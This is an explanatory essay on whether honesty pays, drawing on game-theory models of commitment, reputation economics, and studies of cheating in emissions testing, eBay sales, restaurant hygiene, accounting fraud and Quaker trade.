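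Friedman replies that the best con men do profit from their talent, but honesty pays for most other people. In his hiring example, someone who can pretend at a personal cost of $10 comes out $40 ahead by stealing, so the honesty premium gives him no reason to reform. Someone for whom the strain and slips of pretending cost the equivalent of $60 would lose by trying. The argument therefore holds even though psychopaths exist, as long as gifted liars are fairly rare, but neither Friedman nor Collins has figures on how rare they are.

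Akdeniz and van Veelen describe the result as a never-ending tug of war, because neither a fully committed population nor a fully uncommitted one is stable. When everyone is truly committed to keeping their word, those who fake commitment do well, and people learn to distrust the signals. But anyone who can credibly show commitment has an advantage in a population where nobody is committed.

Better detection doesn't always help honest agents. *Costly hide and seek pays* (2014) models conditional cooperators facing open defectors, who don't hide, and deceivers, who spend resources to pass as cooperators. In this model, better detection of open defectors doesn't necessarily increase cooperation, and deceivers may do better when deception takes more resources. A likely reason is that the three types limit one another. Open defectors outcompete deceivers because they spend nothing on hiding,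 so cooperators who get better at catching open defectors may remove the deceivers' main rivals. An inspection system that catches only clumsy cheats could therefore help skilled ones.

Agents who can't tell real commitment from fake can demand a promise backed by a penalty. In *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, some players pay to arrange an agreement before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and anyone who accepts and then defects owes compensation. These players come to dominate the population if arranging the agreement costs no more than roughly the payoff from mutual cooperation, and if the compensation roughly covers that cost plus the cost of cooperating. For example, if arranging the agreement costs 1 and cooperating costs 2, compensation of about 3 protects a player from people who sign in bad faith. This protection requires someone to enforce the payment, and an opportunist who faces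 an enforced penalty keeps the agreement as readily as an honest person does.

### Keeping a promise that has become costly

Gauthier also has to answer the earlier worry that an agent will break its word once doing so benefits it more than keeping it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Both would gain if they helped each other. But the farmer whose corn is ripe tomorrow knows that his neighbour will have no reason to return the favour, so he doesn't help today, and both lose their harvests.

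Gauthier would say that a farmer with the right disposition should help on the second day because that disposition got him help on the first. The objection is that this confuses acquiring the disposition with acting on it. Acquiring it may have been worthwhile yesterday, but today the neighbour has already helped, and the farmer loses nothing by going home. If the farmer can drop his disposition overnight, his neighbour has little reason to trust it.

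Frank's answer is that someone who would feel guilty about going home may prefer to help, even with nothing further to gain. Akdeniz and van Veelen illustrate this with a trust game in which one player can keep 3 euros or hand them over. If she hands them over, they double to 6, and the other player decides how much to return. A selfish player would return nothing, so the first player keeps her money and the second gets nothing. If the second player is known to prefer returning 4, the first hands over the money and ends with 4, and the second ends with 2. The second player therefore earns 2 euros more than a selfish player would, even though returning the money costs 4 euros at the time.

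The New York Review of Books complained in 1989 that Frank switches between denying that people act for material gain and explaining their virtue by the material gain it brings. The two positions are compatible if one is about motives and the other is about where those motives came from. A woman may return a lost wallet without any thought of reward, even if honesty like hers is common today because it brought her ancestors material gain. But her honesty must then benefit her often enough to make up for every wallet she could safely have kept.

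Van Veelen thinks that evolutionary researchers neglected this explanation for decades. In a post for Cambridge University Press, he argues that they, himself included, spent too much time on the prisoner's dilemma. He also argues that the usual explanations don't show why humans are unusual, since other primates also live in groups of relatives and meet the same individuals repeatedly. Humans plan joint work in which one person contributes before another, and commitment is most valuable in such work.

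He and Akdeniz support this with experiments. In one study, trustees returned more when the other player had chosen to send the money than when they had the same sum to divide but nobody had sent it. A disposition that evolved to encourage trust would produce that difference, while a general preference for equal shares would not. In another experiment, one player could invest 60 kronor, which grew to 100, and a second player then proposed how to split the money. More people invested when the second player could make a promise, and those who promised kept their word.

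This evidence shows that many people have such dispositions, but it is weaker evidence that they spread because they benefited the people who had them. Akdeniz and van Veelen deliberately set aside how people manage to commit credibly. They also acknowledge concerns that laboratory experiments exaggerate decent behaviour and that the participants, usually from rich Western countries, are unrepresentative. Under rival theories, some of the same behaviour could be a habit left over from repeated dealings.

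Commitment can favour violence as well as honesty. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that a mafia boss known to destroy any business that pays too little collects more protection money, even though destroying a business costs him something. Friedman's title refers to a similar case, the man who gets his way because everyone knows he will fight over a slight. People who can choose their partners can avoid the bully and seek out the honest trader, but where they can't, a reputation for violence may be just as profitable as a reputation for keeping promises.

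Designing an agent avoids part of Hume's problem, because the designer can fix a disposition in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes computer programs by the philosopher Peter Danielson that play the prisoner's dilemma and can read their opponents. One approximates Gauthier's constrained maximiser and cooperates with any program that would cooperate in return, including those that cooperate with everyone. Another, the reciprocal cooperator, cooperates only when it must to win the other program's cooperation. It does as well as the constrained maximiser against itself, the constrained maximiser and constant defectors, but better against unconditional cooperators, which it exploits. So as long as there are naive agents to exploit, selection may favour an agent that deals fairly only with those able to protect themselves.

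## When does competition remove cheats, and when does it reward them?

Firms grow or disappear according to the money they make. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that this happens whatever their owners intend. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has gasoline stations. Soon the only people still driving are on that road, and they look like good planners. If the stations move to another road, different travellers keep going, although nobody has changed route.

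Three years later Milton Friedman, David's father, used a similar argument to defend economists' habit of treating firms as if they maximised profit. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes him as saying that natural selection among firms "helps to validate the hypothesis". By the same reasoning, competition will remove cheats if cheating loses money and let them take over if it makes money. Alchian also stressed that a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". So a builder who skimps on cement can prosper in a town where every other builder skimps more.

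### How fast does selection work?

Suppose honest firms have 10 percent of a market and grow 2 percentage points a year faster than dishonest ones. Honest firms' sales start at one ninth of dishonest firms' sales. To reach 90 percent of the market they must be nine times as large, so the ratio has to grow 81-fold. With continuous growth, this takes

ln 81 ÷ 0.02 = 4.39 ÷ 0.02 ≈ 220 years

An advantage of 20 points would cut this to about 22 years. Few industries keep the same products, laws and owners for 220 years, so a small advantage may never have time to matter.

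Luck also hides small advantages. Suppose chance moves each firm's growth up or down by about 20 points in a typical year. If an honest and a dishonest firm start out the same size, the honest one has only about a 59 percent chance of being larger after ten years, despite its 2-point advantage. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Similarly, a firm may have lasted a century through luck, whatever its reputation for honesty.

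Higher profit doesn't always lead to faster growth, either. An honest firm that earns 10 percent on its capital and pays half of that profit to its owners grows 5 percent a year, while a dishonest rival that earns 8 percent and reinvests everything grows 8 percent. Blume and Easley describe a related result by Dutta and Radner, that firms maximising the expected value of payments to their owners keep limited reserves, so a bad enough run of losses will bankrupt them.

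In a model that Blume and Easley published in 2002, a firm's profits depend on prices, and prices depend on which firms are in the market. As one kind of firm grows, another kind can become more profitable, and inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones. Investors may not correct this, because a losing firm can survive as long as it finds investors with mistaken beliefs, even though those with accurate beliefs would refuse to fund it. This seems especially important for honesty, because a cheat can deceive its investors as well as its customers.

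### What does a cheat stand to lose?

Suppose customers trust a firm and it earns an honesty premium of π each year. It can cheat once for an extra gain of *g*. With probability *d*, customers find out and the firm loses the premium from the next year onward, for ever. If the firm values money a year from now at δ times its value today, the premiums it would lose are worth

δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ/(1 − δ)

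Honesty therefore pays if

*d* × δπ/(1 − δ) > *g*

With π = 5 and δ = 0.9, the lost premiums are worth 45. If cheating gains 30, honesty is more profitable only if *d* is more than 30/45, or two thirds. The threshold is the same for a firm that plans to cheat every year until customers find out.

This is a simple version of the condition in Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). They assumed that every customer hears about cheating by the next period, so *d* is 1, and that managers don't value honesty for its own sake. Even then, a firm whose price just covers its costs will cheat, because it has no premium to lose. Customers who want good quality must therefore pay a premium over the cost of producing it, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money".

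In Klein and Leffler's model, new firms can't compete the premium away by cutting prices, because buyers know what good quality costs and assume that anyone who charges too little for it intends to cheat. Firms compete instead by spending on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as an expensive sign with the firm's name on it. This spending uses up the profits, but the firm still has something to lose. When buyers don't know the costs, lavish advertising can reassure them that the firm earns a premium worth protecting.

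Other models differ on whether competition helps. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, finds that firms competing for market share can eliminate the premium that gave them a reason to maintain quality. Hörner, in *Reputation and Competition*, finds that competition can make good firms work harder because disappointed customers can go elsewhere. Both effects can operate in the same market. Suppose cheating again gains 30, customers are certain to discover it, and those who cannot leave keep paying the premium.

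| Market | Premium | Customers who can leave | Loss from cheating | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant seller | 20 | 10% | 18 | No |
| A few rivals | 8 | 80% | 57.6 | Yes |
| Many rivals | 3 | 100% | 27 | No |

With these numbers, some competition makes firms honest, but more competition makes them cheat again. The dominant seller cheats because its customers can't easily switch to another seller, while the firms with many rivals cheat because they have so little to lose.

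Even where honesty is profitable, this condition does little to select for honest dispositions. An opportunist that calculates correctly behaves well when *d* is above two thirds, and earns as much as an honest firm. When *d* is lower, it cheats and earns more. Competition can remove cheats who are impatient or underestimate the risk, but a patient and careful opportunist never does worse than an honest rival unless others can recognise its disposition.

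### New names and short lives

Klein and Leffler also assume that a cheat can't return to the industry under a new name. If it can, and customers pay newcomers the full premium after a year, being caught costs it only 4.5 instead of 45. If cheating is always detected, it becomes unprofitable only when newcomers have to go without the premium for 11 years. Honest newcomers would have to wait just as long, so they are also worse off when cheats can easily change names.

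Customers must also know whose product they bought. If a dairy pours milk from 50 farms into one tank, a farmer who waters his milk keeps all the savings, while all 50 farms share the loss of customers.

Short-lived sellers have less future income to protect. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, found that 40 percent of new vehicle testing stations in New York State stopped testing within their first year. If a firm faces that risk every year, whether or not it cheats, δ falls from 0.9 to 0.54. The lost premiums are then worth about 6, too little to deter cheating that gains 30.

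A known closing date is even worse. In its last year a firm has no future sales to lose, so it cheats, and customers who expect this won't pay the premium that year. The firm then has nothing to lose by cheating the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Klein and Leffler note that the premium can still work if customers know the firm will close someday but don't know of any date by which it must.

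### When cheating makes things cheaper

In the reputation model, customers punish cheating because they are its victims. *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer 2004) considers misconduct that lowers costs and therefore prices. Suppose a coat costs an importer $50 plus a $10 tariff, but a customs official will waive the tariff for a $3 bribe. Competition among bribing importers lowers the price to $53. An importer who pays the tariff then loses $7 on every coat.

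The honest importer may care about more than money. Shleifer assumes that owners value ethical conduct but choose less of it as their income falls. Rivals who cheat push prices down, which reduces an honest owner's income and makes her more likely to cheat too. The bribe is also hard to discover because the importer and the official both gain from it, whereas a firm that has to pay a bribe for a permit it is entitled to has a reason to complain.

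Shleifer's argument requires buyers who care about price but not about how the seller achieved it. Most people, he says, want cheaper shoes and don't care who makes them. Openness won't help an honest importer if her customers would buy the $53 coat even after reading about the bribe. A factory can employ children openly, but his example of companies that manipulate their earnings does involve dishonesty, and there the investors are mistaken rather than indifferent. During the technology bubble, inflated earnings raised a company's share price, which made it cheaper to buy other companies with its own shares. An honest company with a lower share price might be bought before investors learned the truth.

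Shleifer doubts that customers and investors will correct these problems in time, but he expects competition to improve behaviour in the long run because it makes societies richer, and richer people are willing to pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and through law enforcement. He relies on examples and economic reasoning, and doesn't measure how much misconduct competition causes.

In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) dispute the general claim. In their model, intense competition doesn't weaken the ethics of suppliers who care about the consequences of their actions, though it may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and non-profits. In a model by the economist John Thanassoulis, markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by finding a niche, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional response. Competition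 therefore doesn't have to make firms behave as Shleifer describes, but firms that sell identical coats to indifferent buyers have few ways to avoid behaving that way.

### Hidden charges

A firm can also mislead customers about a price they will later pay in full. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson explain why an honest rival may not win those customers by exposing the trick. In their example, a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to provide and, for simplicity, extras such as parking and phone calls cost it nothing. If all guests spend $20 on extras without having thought about them beforehand, competition brings the advertised price down to $80.

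A hotel called Transparent charges $100 with extras included and warns everyone about Hilton's extra charges. A guest who hears the warning can pay Hilton $80 and avoid the extras by bringing a mobile phone or taking a taxi, an inconvenience equivalent to $10. Her stay then costs her $90, so Transparent's warning has helped her get a better deal from its rival. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

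If only some guests overlook the extras, Hilton earns less from them and has to advertise a higher price.

| Guests who overlook extras | Hilton's advertised price | Cost to those guests | Cost to guests who avoid extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 | $100 | $90 |
| 60% | $88 | $108 | $98 |
| 40% | $92 | $112 | $102 |

As long as more than half of guests overlook the extras, those who notice them pay less than $100 at Hilton and have no reason to switch. If fewer than half overlook them, Transparent is cheaper for the guests who notice, and hotels do better by advertising their extras and charging no more than $10 for them. In general, hidden charges can last if the share of unaware customers is greater than the cost of avoiding the charge divided by the charge.

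The model assumes that unaware buyers don't suspect a hidden price, unlike Grossman's skeptical customers, and that aware buyers can easily avoid it. Aware buyers benefit when others are deceived, so their knowledge puts no pressure on the hotel. Gabaix and Laibson cite a report that only 3 percent of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine, although the ink used over a printer's lifetime can cost ten times as much as the printer. Customers do learn, and their bank fees tend to fall the longer they stay with a bank. But new customers keep arriving, some old ones forget, and firms invent new charges.

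In their 2015 book *Phishing for Phools*, George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue more broadly that if one firm declines to exploit a weakness in its customers, another will. They compare such opportunities to a short supermarket checkout queue, which someone will soon join. They assume that buyers have predictable weaknesses, such as giving in to temptations they later regret or believing misleading stories, so a buyer may choose badly even when every price is on display. Where this is true, an honest firm loses sales to rivals that exploit these weaknesses.

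### Cheating on the customer's behalf

Competition can reward cheating when customers want the firm to cheat, as in New York's vehicle emissions tests. Private stations perform the tests, and the state fixes the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Stations therefore can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. The driver keeps a polluting car on the road and the station keeps a repair customer, while other people breathe the exhaust.

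Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the following year. On average, stations passed 93 percent of cars. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for factors such as the car's age, model and mileage. So one more competitor led stations to pass roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first competitor had about three times as large an effect, and each further one added less, up to about the sixth.

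Stations weren't assigned competitors at random, so the comparison could reflect differences between neighbourhoods. Bennett and colleagues have good reasons to think that competition was responsible. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Competition raised pass rates for cars built before 2001, when the rules made it easier to pass a faulty car by erasing its computer's error codes, but had almost no effect on newer cars. It also did not raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

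Testing stations therefore had little reason to cheat on behalf of captive customers, who would stay anyway. In the reputation model, captive customers had the opposite effect, because a dominant seller can safely cheat customers who can't leave.

Each nearby competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.29 percentage points at new stations (those in their first year), compared with 0.07 at established ones. But with no competitors nearby, new stations' pass rate was almost 1 percentage point lower than that of established ones, so they became the more lenient group only with at least five competitors nearby. The average station had 1.6. Bennett and colleagues' conclusion that newcomers lead a "race to the bottom" is therefore more dramatic than their estimates.

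The study is stronger evidence about incentives than about selection. It shows that stations facing more competitors were more lenient and that stations lose customers when they fail cars, but it doesn't show that strict stations closed more often. Official penalties were also rare enough that stations could often cheat without being punished. In 2010, after nearly 7,000 audits, the state revoked the licences of 66 stations and suspended another 109.

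Other industries show similar effects. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition to more emissions cheating by carmakers. The researchers measured competition by each company's market share and the number of similar models a buyer could choose instead. Bennett and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Becker and Milbourn, which found that bond ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market. The companies issuing the bonds pay for the ratings and prefer high ones, while investors bear the cost of inaccurate ones. Bennett and colleagues also cite a study by Snyder in which competing liver transplant centres exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list. Because their competitors did the same, patients ended up in about the same place on the list as if every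 centre had been honest.

### What reverses the pressure?

Competition favours honest firms over cheats if customers are the victims, are likely to find out and can go elsewhere. Honest firms must also earn a large enough premium to make trust worth keeping, and cheats must not be able to start again cheaply. Small changes can determine whether cheating pays. With the earlier figures, raising the chance of detection from 60 to 70 percent increases the expected loss from 27 to 31.5, so cheating that gains 30 is no longer profitable.

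When customers share the gains from cheating, better information can increase cheating. A website that listed every testing station's pass rate would help owners of dirty cars find the most lenient one. The state could remove the pressure on stations to be lenient by assigning each car to a station. It could reverse that pressure by fining owners whose cars fail a roadside check soon after passing a test, because owners would then want an accurate result.

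A rule that makes hotels include unavoidable fees in the advertised price would help with hidden charges, but guests could still overlook optional extras. In the coat example, once the expected fine is more than the $7 a coat that the bribe saves, the importer who pays the tariff has lower costs than the one who bribes and can charge less.

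## Are successful agents honest because honesty pays?

If a customs service fines bribery heavily enough, the most profitable importers should be honest. But seeing that honest importers do well isn't enough to show that honesty made them profitable.

Four explanations would fit a correlation between honesty and success, and more than one can be true. They differ in what else they predict.

| Explanation | If honesty suddenly became easier to check | What else should happen |
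|---|---|---|
| Honesty causes success | Firms that were already honest would gain business | Exposed cheats lose more than their fines |
| Success makes honesty affordable | Little would change | Good conduct follows a windfall and fades when the money runs out |
| Patience, competence or good courts cause both | Little would change | The correlation disappears among firms that are alike in these respects |
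| Successful cheats pass as honest | Some admired firms would turn out to be cheats | The correlation weakens as scrutiny increases |

### The value of a good record

On eBay, buyers and sellers can rate each other after a sale, and a seller's score appears beside every item. At least 15 early studies compared sellers with different scores, and most found that a better score helped. But sellers with better scores may also be more experienced, and so write better descriptions and stock better goods. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) avoided this problem by having one dealer sell similar goods under several names.

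The dealer, John Swanson, had a score above 2,000 with a single negative rating. He prepared 198 usable pairs of similar lots of old postcards. He listed one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under one of seven new names. He sold 63 percent of the lots under his own name and 56 percent of those under the new names. Buyers were willing to pay about 8 percent more for lots under his own name, though the plausible range runs from just below zero to about 17 percent.

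Swanson gave the same service and was equally honest under every name, so differences in skill, wealth or honesty can't explain the premium. Buyers were paying for his record, and an opportunist who had behaved well for 2,000 sales would have earned the same premium.

Resnick and colleagues then bought lots from three of the new sellers and left one or two complaints that the goods were not as described. In 35 further pairs, the complaints had no detectable effect on what buyers would pay. Buyers had good reason to care, because in earlier eBay data, buyers left neutral or negative ratings on 2.5 percent of sales by fairly new sellers who already had one such rating, compared with 0.7 percent of sales by similar sellers with a clean record. An experiment with 35 pairs could miss a small penalty, but a newcomer who cheats once or twice may lose very little.

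### Grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County introduced restaurant hygiene grades in 1998, and unlike Maricopa County's voluntary grades, they soon became compulsory in most of its cities. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years without requiring them to show customers the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and two months later the county began issuing grade cards for restaurant windows.

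Jin and Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score before hygiene grade cards were introduced. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took in about 5 percent more than they would have with a B. As the first explanation predicts, clean kitchens raised revenue once customers could recognise them, without any sudden change in the owners' wealth or patience.

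It is less certain that kitchens became cleaner. The cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent, but inspectors may have graded more generously once a low score could hurt a business. Jin and Leslie answered this objection with hospital records showing that admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended those records from 5 years to 26. It found that southern California had suffered the state's largest salmonella outbreak before grading began, and that illness then fell throughout the region. The original method showed the same "effect" in southern counties that had not changed their grading. In their 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie maintained that illness fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but acknowledged that the fall was not significant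 relative to the rest of the south. The southern comparison seems fairer, because those counties had gone through the same outbreak. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue.

A later project put San Francisco's hygiene scores on the review site Yelp. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that this reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to other restaurants, and that a prominent warning reduced them by a further 9 percent. Restaurants that received a warning were less likely to get a second one.

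These studies show that quality pays when customers can check it. They are weaker evidence about honest character, because a restaurant with a dirty kitchen isn't necessarily lying to anyone. An article in Choices reports that restaurants had worse hygiene in places with many tourists, who seldom come back. This suggests that many owners keep their kitchens only as clean as their customers give them reason to.

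### The cost of being found out

Accounting fraud is a more direct test because it consists of false statements. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 cases that US authorities brought over misstated accounts between 1978 and 2002. On average, the firms lost 38 percent of their market value when the news came out.

Part of that fall only corrected a price that had been too high. For every dollar that false accounts had added to a firm's value, the firm lost that dollar and another $3.08. Expected fines and lawsuits accounted for 36 cents of the extra loss. Karpoff and colleagues attribute the rest to lost reputation, meaning that investors, customers and suppliers would offer the firm worse terms.

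Karpoff and colleagues calculated the reputational loss by subtracting every other loss they could measure from the total, so it includes the effect of any other bad news investors learned at the same time, such as that the managers were incompetent. But this loss was a larger share of the total for firms that did research or had many intangible assets. Such firms rely more on trust because their dealings are hard to write into a contract, so the pattern supports the reputational explanation. The researchers also note that firms lose little reputation over environmental violations, whose victims don't do business with them.

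The penalty is for being found out. A firm that had falsified its accounts for two years was just as dishonest the day before the news broke, but its share price was still high.

### Cheats who count as honest

The collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal gave researchers a way to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. About a fifth of large American public companies had been its clients. From late 2001, journalists, short sellers and the companies' new auditors had reason to search them for fraud.

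After the auditor Arthur Andersen collapsed, its former clients came under extra scrutiny. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared them with other companies. On the measures best suited to this test, frauds that had begun before the collapse were detected about three times as often among Andersen's former clients. Earlier research suggests that these companies had been no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. If so, only about a third of frauds are detected in normal times, with a plausible range of 24 to 45 percent. The true share may be lower, because even the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds.

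Combining this estimate with Karpoff and colleagues' figures shows when fraud would pay on average. Suppose a firm keeps each dollar of inflated value if it isn't caught and loses $3.08 if it is. Fraud then breaks even when the chance of detection is 1 ÷ 4.08, or about 25 percent. If the chance is one third, the firm loses about 35 cents on average for each dollar of inflation. At the bottom of the plausible range, the firm roughly breaks even.

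Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The estimate is based on allegations that companies settled out of court, so nobody proved intent. At that rate, 100 of every 1,000 companies would be committing fraud, and about 67 of those would appear honest in a researcher's data.

How much this distorts the comparison depends on how well companies with undetected fraud are doing. Suppose an honest company is worth $100 million and one caught committing fraud is worth $75 million.

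| Value of a company hiding fraud | Average of all fraudulent companies | Average of companies that look honest |
|---|---|---|
| $89 million | $84 million | $99 million |
| $100 million | $92 million | $100 million |
| $115 million | $102 million | $101 million |

In every row, companies caught in fraud are worth about $25 million less than those that look honest, yet in the last row fraud pays on average. The first row uses the costs that Dyck and colleagues adopt, which are 25 percent of a company's value for a detected fraud and 11 percent for an undetected one that the company has to keep covering up. If those costs are right, even undetected fraud is bad for companies. It can still benefit the managers who commit it, because they often own only a small part of the company.

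Whether cheating is caught depends partly on who has a reason to report it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Detection relied more on employees, the media and industry regulators than on investors, auditors and the securities regulator. People were more likely to expose fraud if they had access to information or could expect a financial reward, while concern for their reputation was generally a weak motive. A dishonest company may therefore keep its good name because its employees have no reason to risk their jobs by reporting it.

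### Does money make firms virtuous?

Waddock and Graves (1997), in *The Corporate Social Performance-Financial Performance Link*, tested whether profit comes before good conduct or after it. They used ratings of large American companies on matters such as community relations, product quality and treatment of employees. Profitable companies might have spare money to spend on good conduct, or good conduct might improve relations with the people a company depends on. The ratings correlated with both earlier and later financial performance, so they concluded that both explanations were correct.

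That result has not held up well. *Revisiting the corporate social performance-financial performance link* (2016) repeated the analysis with more companies over a longer period and concluded that the original findings may not apply to other samples. Even a stable pattern would not have proved much, because a competent manager could produce both good ratings one year and good profits the next.

Better evidence comes from companies that suddenly found it easier to raise money. In *Financial Constraints on Corporate Goodness*, Hong, Kubik and Scheinkman studied the internet bubble, when high share prices helped companies that had been short of money to raise some. Those companies' social responsibility ratings temporarily rose relative to those of companies that had not been short of money. This fits the view that success gives companies the money to behave well.

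Honesty may follow a different pattern from the conduct in these ratings, because a day-care centre costs money and telling the truth often doesn't. Dyck and colleagues cite a study by Wang and co-authors that found companies start more frauds in booms, when monitoring is weaker and managers gain more from cheating. Most measures of fraud in Dyck and colleagues' own data also peaked around 2000, so the boom that made some companies more generous seems to have led others to commit more fraud.

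### Integrity on the website and in the office

*The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) found that about 70 percent of S&P 500 companies advertised integrity as a value on their websites. The values a company advertised had no significant correlation with its performance, as one would expect when companies can make such claims whether or not they are true.

Employees' opinions were more informative. Guiso and colleagues obtained surveys that asked employees at more than 1,000 American firms about their managers' integrity. Firms with higher scores were more profitable, and investors valued them more highly relative to their assets. These differences were modest. A firm that scored higher on integrity than about five-sixths of the others was only slightly more profitable than an average one.

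Well-paid employees may praise everything about their employer, including its honesty. To allow for this, Guiso and colleagues controlled for answers to unrelated statements, such as whether the workplace was physically safe, and the correlation remained. They acknowledge that it doesn't prove causation. Good managers could earn both trust and profits by being competent. The survey measures only honesty toward employees, and a firm can keep its promises to them while misleading its customers.

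Publicly traded firms scored lower on integrity than similar private ones. Guiso and colleagues suggest that the stock market is slow to recognise the value of integrity, so managers focused on the current share price have reason to neglect it. If this explanation is right, a trait can be profitable in the long run and still become less common where owners judge managers by this year's share price.

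### Trusting too much

*The right amount of trust* (Butler, Giuliano and Guiso, 2009) reports that, in surveys, income rises with how much people trust others up to a point, and then falls. Trusting far too much or too little costs a person an amount of income comparable to what they would lose by not going to college. This differs from the pattern we would expect if honesty always paid, in which the most honest people would be among the richest.

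Their explanation is that people judge others by themselves. Very honest people expect too much honesty and take too many risks. Those who trusted most reported being cheated more often by banks, plumbers, mechanics and sellers of second-hand goods. Dishonest people expect to be cheated and turn down good deals. In the version published in 2016, people did best if their expectations were close to the population's average trustworthiness.

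The surveys measured trust, which Butler and colleagues link to honesty with an experiment in which trustworthy players also expected more of others. Causation could also run the other way, since losing money to a cheat may teach a person to trust less. But if Butler and colleagues are right, honest people lose income because they misjudge others, and a reliable way to check a plumber's record would help them more than it would help a cynic. Gauthier's calculation also leaves out a disadvantage of being a cynic, because it assumes that honest and dishonest people are equally good at recognising a conditional cooperator.

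### Quaker merchants

The Quakers are a well-known example of honesty that seemed to pay. In the 1690s they were less than 2 percent of London's population but about 17 percent of its overseas merchants. A London merchant could not watch a partner in Philadelphia and would have had difficulty suing him, so a reputation for honesty should have been valuable.

After travelling in the United States in 1904, the German sociologist Max Weber argued in *The Protestant Sects and the Spirit of Capitalism* that belonging to a sect certified a person's good character, and particularly their creditworthiness. Unlike churches, which people were born into, sects such as the Baptists examined applicants' conduct before admitting them. A newcomer to a town could get credit by joining, and a member who cheated risked losing both his membership and his credit. Because the congregation vetted its members,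 a merchant could be trusted without opening his books to outsiders.

Quakers might have prospered in trade because they were already honest, because other members watched them, or because they had a network of people to trade with. Organised monitoring is a weaker explanation because London's Quakers began to police business regularly only after 1750, long after they had become prominent in trade (Sahle, 2017). The Economic History Society's summary of the research, *Quakers, coercion and pre-modern growth*, adds that earlier Quaker businessmen in financial trouble wrote about bankruptcy and prison but not about expulsion. Gossip may still have kept some of them honest, though it leaves fewer records than formal discipline.

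There is also little support for the idea that Quakers succeeded because they were unusually honest. *An investigation of Early Modern Quakers' Business Ethics* rejects the claim that their success came from a unique blend of honesty, reliability and prompt payment. A review of Sahle's book, quoted by Bell (2022) in *Considering the Quaker Way of Business*, reports that Quakers and other writers gave merchants much the same advice. But advice is weak evidence of conduct, because merchants may not have followed it.

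That makes the network a more plausible explanation for the Quakers' success, but mostly by elimination. A Quaker merchant with fellow believers in Philadelphia could have found customers and heard news sooner, whether or not he was especially honest. Honesty and connections are also hard to separate in Akerlof's Indian firms. If the network explains the Quakers' success, they should have had their greatest advantage on routes between places where many Quakers lived.

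The Quakers' success may even have come before their emphasis on honesty. Sahle describes the later policing as part of an effort to promote the Society's reputation. Her publisher, Boydell & Brewer, says that honesty in business became a guiding principle during an eighteenth-century "Quaker reformation". According to Bell, nineteenth-century Americans regarded Quaker merchants as unusually successful and moral, and could easily have assumed that the morality came first.

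Expulsions can also make a group look more honest than it is. Suppose there are 100 Quaker merchants and 100 others, and 10 in each group fail to pay their debts. If the Quakers expel their 10, the remaining 90 have a perfect record, although Quakers behaved no better than anyone else. A lender could still sensibly prefer the 90, but their record wouldn't show that belonging to the sect made merchants more honest, or that they prospered because of their honesty.

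### How to separate the explanations

The most promising test would use a sudden change in how easily customers can check honesty, because such a change leaves a firm's wealth, patience and skill unchanged. Researchers would need to measure honesty beforehand, while cheats still had no reason to hide. They could take cars with a known fault to several hundred garages and record which ones billed for unnecessary repairs. They would then pick half the towns at random, and inspectors would repeat the visits there and publish the results.

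If garages that were already honest then grew faster in those towns than elsewhere, honesty would be causing their success. If they were richer in all the towns from the start and publication made no difference, wealth or a third factor would be the more likely explanation. Giving cash grants to randomly chosen garages before the secret visits would show whether money makes them more honest. The visits would also reveal which popular garages had been cheating.

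Researchers would then follow the garages for several years. Closures and new branches would show selection, and dishonest garages that reformed would show the effect of incentives.

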